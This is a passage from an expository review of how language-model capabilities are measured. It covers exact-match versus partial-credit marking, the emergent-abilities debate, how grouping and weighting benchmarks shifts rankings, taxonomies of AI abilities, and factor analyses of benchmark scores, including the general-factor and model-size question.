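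Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of benchmarks used only exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Partial credit retains more information, but someone has to decide which errors are small. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 would be a near miss if scored by the number of wrong digits, because only one is wrong, but it is 7,000 too low.

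A score also depends on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose model A always solves the same 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, both average 50%. With ten attempts, if one success is enough, A still scores 50% and B scores about 99.9%. If all ten attempts must succeed, A still scores 50% but B scores about 0.1%. B looks better if the claim is that a model can solve the problems at all, and much worse if the claim is that users can rely on it.

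Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can have stranger marking problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark. It cites another in which agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Differences that large can exceed the gap between two competing systems, yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

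### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have disputed whether larger models suddenly acquire new abilities, and the dispute centred on a choice of marking rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. In three-digit addition, for example, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Such jumps worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

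*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in scores came from the marking. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are roughly independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, as p rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5. But the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough.

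Multiple choice can create a jump in a different way. If a question has two options and the probability a model assigns to the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, the model's mark goes from 0 to 1, though the model has barely changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice marking. When they re-marked the same arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting errors, the improvement looked smooth.

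Later work showed that this explanation was incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark throughout their training. It replaced right-or-wrong marks with two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve abruptly at about the same point in training. Berti and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-3 curves were as smooth as Schaeffer and colleagues claimed.

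Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly agrees with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting conditions at each size. At some sizes, the models split into a group that learned to add numbers longer than those in training and a group that did not. The split remained under a continuous measure, so the marking method had not caused it. As the models got larger, the chance of succeeding rose mostly gradually. Researchers who train only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump when the odds of success had changed only slightly. However, nobody has repeated the experiment with hundreds of full-sized models.

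*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. In the five-digit example, partial credit would have given forecasters earlier warning, but the jump from 8% to 59% is real for anyone who needs correct sums, whatever caused it.

### Starting with rough definitions

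One could object that every science begins with rough definitions and improves them, as happened with temperature. Bean and colleagues accept that the science of evaluating language models is at an early stage and that designers will have to make trade-offs.

The history of AI partly supports the objection. Raji and colleagues describe how researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared tests in the 1980s, with public training data and an independent scorer. Researchers could then check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year. They did not need a theory of language to benefit. Frequent changes to a definition would also have made it hard to compare new systems with old ones.

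But those tests were for specific jobs, such as turning speech into text, where people could see whether a system was useful. Researchers can improve a definition of "reasoning" only if they know what the definition was and compare the results with other evidence. The *GSM-Symbolic* dispute went fairly well because the original team stated its definition and published its questions, so critics could separate arithmetic from the rest. Many benchmarks do not allow this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the benchmarks presented some evidence of construct validity, and for some, that evidence was only the designers' suggestion that their test better reflected what users want. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

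A rough definition is less of a problem in a laboratory than in a purchasing decision, because a buyer who reads "reasoning: 90%" may act on it before researchers revise the definition.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of which would help researchers refine a rough definition:

1. Define the capability, state what the test leaves out and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that capability, for example by testing separately whether models can follow the answer format.
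3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. When reusing old questions, explain their limitations and compare scores on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the intended capability or from something else.
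8. Justify the test's construct validity, from the definition through to the final claims.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K. Its designers described the problems as a way to probe informal reasoning, and said that both reading comprehension and logical reasoning made them difficult. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes, perhaps by rating what each problem requires. The designers also saw that arithmetic could interfere and gave their own model a calculator, but they did not include one in the benchmark, so later scores depended partly on the testing setup. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, and that people who interpret it as a test of "logical reasoning" should explain the connection more clearly.

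## How sorting tests under capability names changes the result

After models have taken several tests, someone usually sorts the tests into named groups and averages the scores within each group. Readers then see one figure for "reasoning" and another for "knowledge". The choice of groups can determine which model appears better.

Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics, 50 in logic and 60 in law, while model B scores 60, 70 and 65. A benchmark could reasonably measure "reasoning" as the average of mathematics and logic, in which case A leads by 70 to 65, or as the average of logic and law, in which case B leads by 67.5 to 55.

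An overall score that gives each group equal weight depends on the groups too:

| Groups | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic; law | 65 | 65 |
| Mathematics; logic and law | 72.5 | 63.75 |
| Mathematics and law; logic | 62.5 | 66.25 |

Depending on how the tests are grouped, the models tie, A wins or B wins, even though their answers are the same. With G equally weighted groups, each test in a group of n tests has a weight of 1/(G × n). Here a test counts for half of the total if it is alone in its group and a quarter if it shares the group with another test. A's 30-point lead in mathematics therefore shifts the overall difference by 15 points in A's favor in the second row but only 7.5 in the others.

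Weighting every test equally avoids this problem, and A then leads by 66.7 to 65. But the result now depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. If the designers add a second law test and both models get the same law scores as before, the models tie at 65. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) describe a real case of uneven weighting. The benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average over all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. They see no reason why law should be a better indicator of general intelligence than chemistry.

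### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that tests with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy to assume that tests with different names measure different things. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists now worry mainly about jangle fallacies, partly because standard statistical tools are good at finding redundant tests.

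Reading tests provide an example of jingle. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* discusses two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" that correlated at only 0.21 in one study of fairly skilled readers and 0.15 in another, so differences on one test account for about 4% and 2% of the variation on the other. Two researchers who each used a different one of these tests could easily disagree about who reads well.

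Grit, or sustained passion and perseverance for long-term goals, may be an example of jangle. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* reports that researchers measured grit in much the same way as older traits such as conscientiousness. Together with measures of motivation, those traits accounted for most of what grit could explain about academic achievement. The theories behind grit and conscientiousness still differ, so the overlap doesn't prove they are the same.

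In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) in effect looked for both mistakes in AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, four for capabilities and seven for safety. After setting aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they measured how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are informative, benchmarks with the same label should agree closely, and more closely than benchmarks with different labels.

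Most of the capability labels failed the second part of this test, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. The team also predicted which items each model would get right, using either one ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. Separate estimates improved the predictions slightly less when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. A suite that reports "reasoning" and "knowledge" separately may therefore give nearly the same information twice.

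By contrast, benchmarks that shared a safety label often ranked the models quite differently, and some pairs showed no agreement at all. This was true of many safety labels, such as "refusal" and "bias".

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a capability label. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to free-response refusal tests. Sorting these benchmarks by their results alone might therefore produce a "multiple choice" group rather than a "refusal" group.

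These results suggest jingle and jangle but don't prove either. General progress can make tests of two distinct abilities rank models in much the same order, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Tests under one label may also agree weakly because the label deliberately covers several unrelated things. For example, the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together.

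Outside evidence can help separate these explanations, as it did for Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends comparing how two tests relate to other measures, but researchers must still decide how large a difference has to be to count. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* describes a program that finds psychological tests whose names don't match their wording. The number of jingle and jangle fallacies it found depended on the chosen cutoff, but the ratio between them stayed about the same.

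### Four taxonomies of ability

Desai and colleagues started with existing benchmarks and labelled them. Other researchers start with a taxonomy (a list of defined capabilities) and look for tests to match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists a different set of ten. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 to help policymakers compare AI with people, have nine scales. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 domains divided into 91 subskills.

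| Taxonomy | Where the categories come from | How a model gets its level | What it leaves out | What a low level supposedly explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities | Graders award up to 10% for each ability | Physical abilities and specialised job skills | Why a model falls short despite its strengths |
| Burnell and colleagues | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | The share of a human sample that it beats | Speed, creativity and propensities as separate categories | Trouble with real tasks that need the ability |
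| OECD | Human abilities, with advice from AI researchers and psychologists | Experts choose a level from 1 to 5 | Separate scales for hearing, attention and reasoning | How far AI is from meeting a job's demands |
| Fang and colleagues | Textbooks and research on human cognition | It gets none, because the team classified papers | Abilities with no observable counterpart in models, such as fine motor control | A possible weakness in a more basic ability |

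*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' categories with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of these, including smell and touch, and rearranged the rest into ten. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available but may reach different totals. In their own grading, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

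Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions. The human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. They expect a system that scores below the human median on any of the ten abilities to struggle in at least some real situations. For example, a system that plans badly would probably have trouble with long tasks. They accept that researchers still need to test such links. They published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because good tests are scarce for several abilities, including attention and learning. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition to build the missing tests.

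The OECD spent five years on its indicators. For the technical report, 32 experts wrote the chapters and another 25 reviewed them. To reach a level, a system must show most of that level's abilities "consistently and reliably". The published ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, so they are of little use for judging current models. All of them were 2 or 3, which the OECD says is partly a result of how it built the scales. The experts put steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper ones. A 2 for vision and a 2 for creativity would therefore not mean AI was equally close to humans in both.

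The OECD's nine ratings also don't describe the abilities of any one system. AI received a 3 for both language and creativity, but the creativity rating rests on systems such as AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2 for creativity. The OECD has since compared the levels with what different occupations require to estimate which jobs AI might affect.

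Fang and colleagues arrange abilities in three layers, with those that develop earlier in people and support other abilities lower down. Memory is in the lowest layer, theory of mind in the middle and moral reasoning at the top. They argue that moral reasoning builds on theory of mind because judging an action often requires working out what the person intended. A model that fails a moral test may therefore have misread the intention rather than applied a bad principle, which testers could check by asking about the intention separately. Fang and colleagues present these links as hypotheses about models because the evidence comes from people.

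One study used AI models to sort 15,934 research papers by the abilities they examined. Of these papers, 21.3% directly studied reasoning and 0.7% directly studied theory of mind. Two cognitive scientists who classified a sample of 50 papers sometimes disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.70 out of a possible 1.

### What counts as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues split memory among several categories. Long-term storage is the ability to keep new information, such as the topic of yesterday's conversation. Long-term retrieval covers recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up. Working memory and general knowledge are categories of their own. GPT-5 got 0 of 10 points for storage, 4 for retrieval, 4 for working memory and 9 for general knowledge. These marks can produce very different "memory" scores:

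| What counts as memory | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Storage | 0% |
| Storage and retrieval | 20% |
| Storage, retrieval and working memory | 27% |
| Storage, retrieval and general knowledge | 43% |
| Retrieval and general knowledge | 65% |

Of these scores, Hendrycks and colleagues reported only the one in the first row, but each of the others comes from a reasonable way to sort the same marks. The standard list of 16 human abilities treats storage and retrieval as one ability. Fang and colleagues count working memory as part of memory. Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of the world as part of memory, but put working memory under "executive functions", the abilities that direct behaviour towards a goal.

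The last row follows from another distinction that Burnell and colleagues make. If a system can recall old facts but cannot take in new ones, they call this a failure of learning rather than of memory. GPT-5's zero for storage might then count against its learning score. Its developers might look for a different remedy as a result, even though the model's limitation would be the same.

The grouping also affects the total. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged storage and retrieval and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57%.

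The OECD combines knowledge, learning and memory in one scale and rated AI at level 3, the highest level it gave for any capability. It notes that systems at this level cannot learn in real time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storage because of much the same weakness, which they compare to amnesia, while on the OECD's scale it only keeps AI from reaching level 4.

Tools also complicate the comparison. Suppose an assistant saves notes on each conversation and reads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes could help it pass a memory test. But they acknowledge that a system that looks up historical facts on the internet shows an ability to search rather than to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and searches as workarounds that can hide a weak memory. The two views could lead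 to different scores for the same assistant, though someone who only needs it to remember a client's preferences may not care which view is right.

The placement of social understanding varies even more. Hendrycks and colleagues have no social category. They put theory of mind under reasoning, where it is worth 2 of the 10 points, and GPT-5 got both. They count recognising emotions in faces towards vision. Burnell and colleagues make "social cognition" one of their ten abilities and include negotiation, persuasion and deception in it.

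On the OECD's scale for social interaction, language models such as GPT-4o were rated level 2. They had strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog Aibo, which has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems, was also rated level 2. The rating would not help a company predict how either one would deal with an angry customer. Fang and colleagues separate theory of mind from social interaction, which would let a tester distinguish a model that misunderstands the customer from one that understands but replies tactlessly.

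### Should tests of AI use human categories?

All four taxonomies borrow from research on people. One advantage is that readers already have some idea of what "memory" and "attention" mean, and psychologists have studied how to test them for more than a century. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that a severe weakness in one broad ability usually impairs a person's everyday life. That is a reason to check each ability in AI systems too.

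A list of capabilities based on human ones can also show what AI researchers have neglected. Fang and colleagues found that six domains, including emotion and moral reasoning, were each the direct subject of fewer than 2% of papers. A taxonomy based on popular benchmarks could easily have left them out.

Critics object that some of these categories describe how people differ from one another. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes largely from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. An ability that everyone has to the same degree would not form a group, because the scores would not vary. Nearly every healthy adult can remember talking to someone an hour ago, so people's scores on a test of this would barely differ, but a chatbot may fail it as soon as the user opens a new conversation.

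A model can also have one skill but lack another that accompanies it in people. Fang and colleagues note that models can do well on hard problems with many steps and still be unreliable at counting. An examiner can assume that a person who solves olympiad problems can also count, but needs to check this for a model.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

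One example is a personality test on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Such tests include pairs like "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and the tester reverses the score for the second, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to every statement then averages 3. In one large sample, people's averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like a fairly typical person even though its answers did not depend on the content of the statements.

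Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance before they compare people with models. This condition holds if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score, ξ is the ability, y is a level of that ability, g is a group of test takers and F is the distribution of scores. In other words, test takers with the same ability should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

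Suppose a test item requires repeating nine digits. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model can copy them from its prompt. A model could then outscore a person with an equally good working memory, and the condition would fail. Researchers can look for such items by estimating, separately for people and for models, how strongly each item's score depends on the ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that passing a test validated on people may not be adequate evidence that a language model has the capacity being tested.

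These objections are strongest against reusing human tests unchanged, but researchers can borrow the categories without the tests. Burnell and colleagues define each ability by what a system achieves rather than how it works. They added "text perception" because models take in text directly, while people have to see or touch it. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and AI systems to have abilities that people lack.

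Evidence for a theory of human abilities doesn't automatically support the way someone applies it to AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this distinction to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Psychologists developed Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory independently of any verdict on AI. The adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark were later choices, and the paper says researchers should disclose them. A century of research on people does not show that each ability should count for 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

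Explanations also need their own evidence. A psychologist can attribute a child's trouble with mental arithmetic to poor working memory because studies of children have linked the two. The same link may not hold for a model that writes out its calculations or uses a calculator.

Sühr and colleagues would rather find out how models differ and build new categories from those differences. They admit this will be difficult, partly because nobody has settled what the population of models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of a few originals. Models also change so quickly that any sample may soon be out of date.

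Until someone solves these problems, human categories seem a sensible guide to what to test. They are a much weaker guide to which scores to average, because that depends on whether the abilities are correlated across models. Researchers can investigate this by looking for patterns in many models' scores. Or they can avoid sorting each question under a single name by rating it on several abilities at once, as one system does with 18 scales.

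## Capabilities inferred from patterns in scores

Researchers can also use the scores to decide which tests belong together. In factor analysis, the method behind much of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, they look for a small number of unobserved variables, called latent factors, that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Studies that apply it to language models have found between one and eight factors.

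### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. To find the correlation between each pair of tests, the analyst multiplies each model's two rescaled scores together and averages the products over all the models. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of rescaled scores match, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

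Suppose tests 1 and 2 are in mathematics, tests 3 and 4 are in law, and a large number of models produce these correlations:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Test 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Test 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1 |

The factor model is

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's rescaled test scores, and f is the list of its values on the latent factors. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, one for each combination of test and factor. A loading is how much a test score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The last term, e, is the rest of each score, which comes from things like luck or a skill that only one test requires. The analyst observes only x, chooses how many factors to use, and then finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between test scores.

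With two factors, one solution gives tests 1 and 2 loadings of (0.8, 0.4) and tests 3 and 4 loadings of (0.8, −0.4). If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For tests 1 and 2 this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and for tests 1 and 3 it is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48, as in the table. The two factors account for 0.8² + 0.4², or 80%, of the variance in each test. This 80% is the test's common variance, the part it shares with other tests.

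An analyst would probably call the first factor "general ability", because it raises all four scores equally. The second factor raises mathematics scores and lowers law scores.

### Rotating the factors

Another analyst could describe the same models differently. If the two factors are the axes of a graph, each test is a point whose coordinates are its loadings. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates but doesn't move the points. Tests 1 and 2 now have loadings of about (0.85, 0.28), and tests 3 and 4 have about (0.28, 0.85). This description has no general ability, because one factor mainly affects mathematics and the other mainly affects law.

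The rotated factors fit the scores exactly as well as the original ones. A model with values of 1 on general ability and 0.5 on the contrast has a predicted score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 on test 1 and 0.6 on test 3. After the rotation, the same model has values of about 1.06 on the mathematics factor and 0.35 on the law factor, and the predicted scores are still 1.0 and 0.6. Testing more models could not show which description is right, because both give the same predicted score for every model on every test.

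If the analyst lets factors correlate, a third description fits equally well:

| Description | Tests 1 and 2 | Tests 3 and 4 | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability and a contrast | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 |
| Two separate abilities | (0.85, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.85) | 0 |
| Two related abilities | (0.89, 0) | (0, 0.89) | 0.6 |

The choice of rotation also affects how much of the common variance the largest factor explains, so a reported figure such as 80% partly reflects that choice. General ability explains 80% in the first description, whereas each factor explains 50% in the second.

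Analysts usually choose a rotation by a rule. A common one, oblimin, favors simple patterns in which each test depends mostly on one factor, and it allows the factors to correlate. Simple patterns are easier to name, but simplicity is not evidence that the factors correspond to anything inside a model. Researchers need information beyond the scores to learn whether they do. For example, if extra training in mathematics raised scores on tests 1 and 2 and left law scores unchanged, the descriptions with a mathematics factor would be more useful than the one with a general ability.

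### Tests, models and the number of factors

The factors also depend on which tests the analyst includes. With tests 1 and 2 alone, a single factor would explain everything the tests share, and the distinction between mathematics and law would disappear. Krakauer (2026) gives a real example in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but summarises all the variation in the scores, including variation peculiar to one test. In a set of five benchmarks with 19 models, the programming test HumanEval had a weight of 0.45 on the first component, about the same as the other four. When Krakauer added a harder knowledge test, HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20. But only nine models had scores on all six tests, so the loss of ten models may account for some of the change.

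The choice of models matters at least as much. As with people, an ability that most models in a sample share does not appear as a factor. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival approach based on 18 abilities defined in advance, points out that an ability most of the models lack does not appear either. For instance, if no model in a sample can do a dangerous task, researchers will learn nothing about that ability from the analysis.

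Mixing old and new models can create a general factor. Suppose mathematics and translation scores are unrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test, and both averages rise by 20 points from one year to the next. Across a pool with equal numbers of models from the two years, the correlation between the tests is 0.8, because a model that is good at mathematics is probably a new one, and new models are also better at translation on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns of this effect in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

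Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Many rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component accounts for, in units of one test's variance. In the example with four tests, the eigenvalues are 2.76, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20. Kaiser's rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, so it keeps one. Parallel analysis keeps components whose eigenvalues are larger than random data of the same size would usually produce, and it would also keep one. But the correlations came from a model with two factors. Other rules put more weight on fitting the data closely and tend to keep more factors. On the data in *One Capability or Many?*, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor, while a standard measure that balances fit against complexity selects four.

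Even with better statistics, inferring capabilities from scores still requires judgment. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The structures ranged from six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, to a single general ability, with combinations in between. On a common measure of misfit, where lower is better, four of the six scored 0.04 or 0.05. The structure with the lowest misfit combined a general ability with six specific ones that could correlate. But it predicted held-back answers much worse than most of the others, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The structure with six unrelated abilities had the highest misfit but tied for the best predictions, at 0.95.

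Hardy and colleagues based their later analysis on a structure with a general ability plus uncorrelated specific ones, which did well on both measures. Under all six structures, some pairs of items were more closely related than the factors could explain, so none fully accounts for the scores.

### From one factor to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language benchmarks. Using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance.

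The factor names are less precise than they sound. A test of social bias, a test of common misconceptions and a test of spotting toxic comments all loaded heavily on "reasoning", while questions from a law-school entrance exam loaded on it only moderately. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias and misconception tests may require models to reason instead of repeating stored associations. The language modelling factor may partly reflect how the tasks were scored, because most of them shared an unusual method based on the probabilities a model gives to text.

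With so few models, the fit was poor. One standard index was 0.70, and social scientists usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, produced a similar grouping, which gives the result some support. There was also evidence from how the models were trained. Those trained to follow instructions tended to be better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A single general ability would not easily explain this pattern, though the models also differed in many other ways.

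Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, assigned 12 tests to four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, then checked whether the scores fitted that grouping. This method, confirmatory factor analysis, differs from exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst lets every test load on every factor. They began with 3,862 models, many of them near copies, and reduced these to 591.

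The four planned abilities did not fit the scores acceptably. The structure that did fit had a general factor that affected every test and a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. According to Kearns, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. A general factor is also common in people's test scores, where it accounts for 40% to 50%. Summarising the result as "one factor" leaves out the smaller one.

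Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it tended to do well on tasks involving software tools and less well in vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

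The largest count comes from Maimon and colleagues. *One Capability or Many?* reports that they found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a minimum for the total variance explained.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of proposed structures | A general factor and one smaller factor |
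| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Parallel analysis | One component and a borderline second |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance minimum | Eight factors |

The ADeLe Team attributes such disagreements mainly to changing samples of models and to benchmarks that cover too little. *One Capability or Many?* gives as much weight to the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The published results cannot separate these explanations, because the studies differ in all these respects at once. But they do show that the claim "language models have three abilities" is incomplete unless it names the models, the tests and the rule.

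### What the largest factor represents

The studies agree more closely that scores on almost all benchmarks rise together. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are why Epoch AI also publishes a single capability index.

There are at least two ways to explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. But in the deep world, a developer who improved a model's mathematics could expect its legal work to improve too, whereas in the contingent world the developer would have to work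 on each separately. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming with tools and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Psychologists have argued about human intelligence in similar terms for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that one component summarises many tests from the theory that a single capacity causes the scores. An old alternative theory is that each test draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also need. This overlap would produce a general factor even if there were no general ability.

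A dominant factor in language models' scores may also reflect model size, which is commonly measured by the number of parameters. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis with five factors produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. The analysis did not use the models' sizes, yet size accounted for about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

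Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two. Instead of leaving the factors free, it makes each depend partly on size:

f = w log(n) + u,

where n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each ability, and u is the part of the model's abilities that size doesn't explain. It also transforms the test scores to allow for guessing and for the way progress slows near the top and bottom of a scale.

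In this version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. The first covered tasks such as counting objects and reading dates, and the second covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third involved keeping track of several steps and appeared mainly in the largest models.

It would be natural to credit the disappearance of the dominant factor to the new equation for size, but Kearns's own comparison points to the transformation:

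| Test scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor had already disappeared before size was added to the model. *One Capability or Many?* acknowledges that it at first wrongly attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to the correction for size. In that study's own data, a similar transformation instead increased the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

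Model size still clearly matters. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues also found that the relation between size and their general factor stayed very stable after they allowed for model design and who had submitted the models. But a general ability that correlates with size can still be real, because the two will correlate closely if larger models are better at most things. A user choosing between a large and a small model wants to know about that difference in ability, whatever caused it.

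Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured capabilities model did better than the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model is therefore a promising way to include size, but it has not yet been shown to improve prediction.

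### The fall from 92% to 64%

If the general factor depends on which models are in the sample, it may change as models change. Krakauer grouped models by period and calculated the first component's share of the variance on four tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

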